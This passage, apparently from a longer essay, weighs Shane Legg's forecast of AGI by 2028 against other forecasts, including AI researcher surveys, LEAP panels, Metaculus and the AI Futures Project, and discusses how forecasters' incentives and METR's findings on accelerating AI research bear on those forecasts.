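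The best defense of the later statements is the record of other people with the same motive. In Todd's comparison, company leaders came closer than forecasters with nothing to sell, who expected too little, most of all in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar reward. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027. AI solved one of the seven in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of them, followed in November.

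Forecasts from people with a motive to exaggerate should therefore be checked, but the motive is a poor reason to assume the opposite is true. However, Todd's comparison covers only 18 months of unusually fast progress. Over the previous decade, self-driving car companies had the same incentives, and their forecasts were years too early.

Incentives may matter more when someone has to decide whether AGI has arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Jensen Huang nor Greg Brockman gave a definition, a test or a threshold when they said AGI had arrived. Legg could do the same in 2028 and declare himself right. He has so far done the opposite with Astra, but a forecaster shouldn't have to judge his own forecast. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a forecasting project that surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, handles this better by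 counting AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panelists agree.

### Whether he made it come true

If AGI arrives in 2028, it will be partly because Legg expected it to and worked to make it happen. After predicting AGI, he spent sixteen years trying to build it, and DeepMind's success drew money and rivals into the field. OpenAI's founders started their company in 2015 partly because they worried about Google controlling AGI through DeepMind.

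Legg argued that cheap computing power would lead people to the right algorithms. If he and his rivals brought the date forward by spending far more than he had projected, that wouldn't make the forecast less accurate, but its success would be weaker evidence for his argument because it would owe more to their determination.

Determination and money can't make a forecast come true if the idea behind it doesn't work. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project, said he could build a model of a human brain within ten years. The European Union later put hundreds of millions of euros into a larger project he had conceived, but it didn't produce the model. Legg deserves credit for picking an idea that worked.

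It is hard to say how much Legg's efforts moved the date. The AGI-09 respondents shifted their estimates by only a few years when asked to imagine an extra $100 billion of funding, although a typo reduced this to $1 billion on some forms. If they were right, neither Legg nor anyone else could have hurried AGI by much. Hassabis thinks the race brought it forward by perhaps ten years. His figure is rough, but it deserves more weight because he has watched the money being spent, while the respondents were guessing. But most of that money came from companies that Legg didn't run. He probably had a real influence on the date, but a small one compared with that of the investors who came in after ChatGPT.

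### Rival forecasts in late 2026

| Who | When asked | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Unaided machines beat humans at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus users | February to spring 2026 | First general AI system | Median 2031 or 2032 |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | AGI, by a strict definition | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
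| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | November 10, 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Legg, according to Digg | November 25, 2026 | AGI, definition not given | 65% before 2028 |

The survey of AI researchers, which Korzekwa and others at AI Impacts helped to run, is the largest of these and the most out of date. Its median date for machines beating people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Respondents also gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116, although a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do their jobs. The answers depend too heavily on the wording of the questions to support much precision.

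LEAP's figures are more recent. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' median of 2050 applies only if AGI comes before 2100. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, their forecasts imply a 50% chance of AGI by the late 2050s. That is about thirty years after Legg's date, but for a much harder target than minimal AGI.

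The experts' central dates have changed little. They were 2040 at AGI-09, 2040 to 2050 in Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2047 in 2023 and 2050 in LEAP. The definitions became stricter over that time, so the dates hide some movement towards Legg's forecast. Hinton and Bengio have come to accept his date, but the typical panelist hasn't.

The panelists' record gives some reason to doubt them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and this happened in about a year. But the experts may underestimate the pace of progress in mathematics and still be right about skills that are hard for machines to practice, so this is a reason to move their date earlier rather than discard it.

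Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, are much closer to Legg's. *AGI Timelines*, a newsletter from February 2026, put the site's median at 2031, with a 25% chance by 2027. A later copy of the listing in Longterm Wiki puts it at August 2032, based on about 1,800 forecasters. Both figures are secondhand and older than the news that led other people to change their forecasts in November.

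That news came from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In response, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had put the chance of such an acceleration below 4%.

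The AI Futures forecasters' target of beating top experts at virtually everything is close to full AGI, so by their figures Legg's forecast for minimal AGI looks cautious. But they change their minds often. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Frequent revision is good practice when news arrives this fast, but it makes their agreement with Legg in any one month weak support for his forecast. The 65% that Digg attributes to Legg came fifteen days after their update, and he may have been reacting to the same report.

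Others read the METR findings more cautiously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected case. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, had already argued in September against the idea that AI self-improvement would soon become a runaway process.

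Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the objection that bears most directly on Legg's forecast. Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings, but came to think that people were drawing too much from them. The findings are evidence that AI can automate AI research. People who expect AGI late mostly accept that this may happen, but argue that progress elsewhere will then wait on work such as collecting data in other fields, so nothing METR measured at Anthropic should change their minds. Legg's minimal AGI has to handle those fields too, because an ordinary person can learn an unfamiliar job without anyone preparing the data first. Faster AI research would bring his date closer if it produced a system that could do the same, but METR's report contains little evidence about whether it will.
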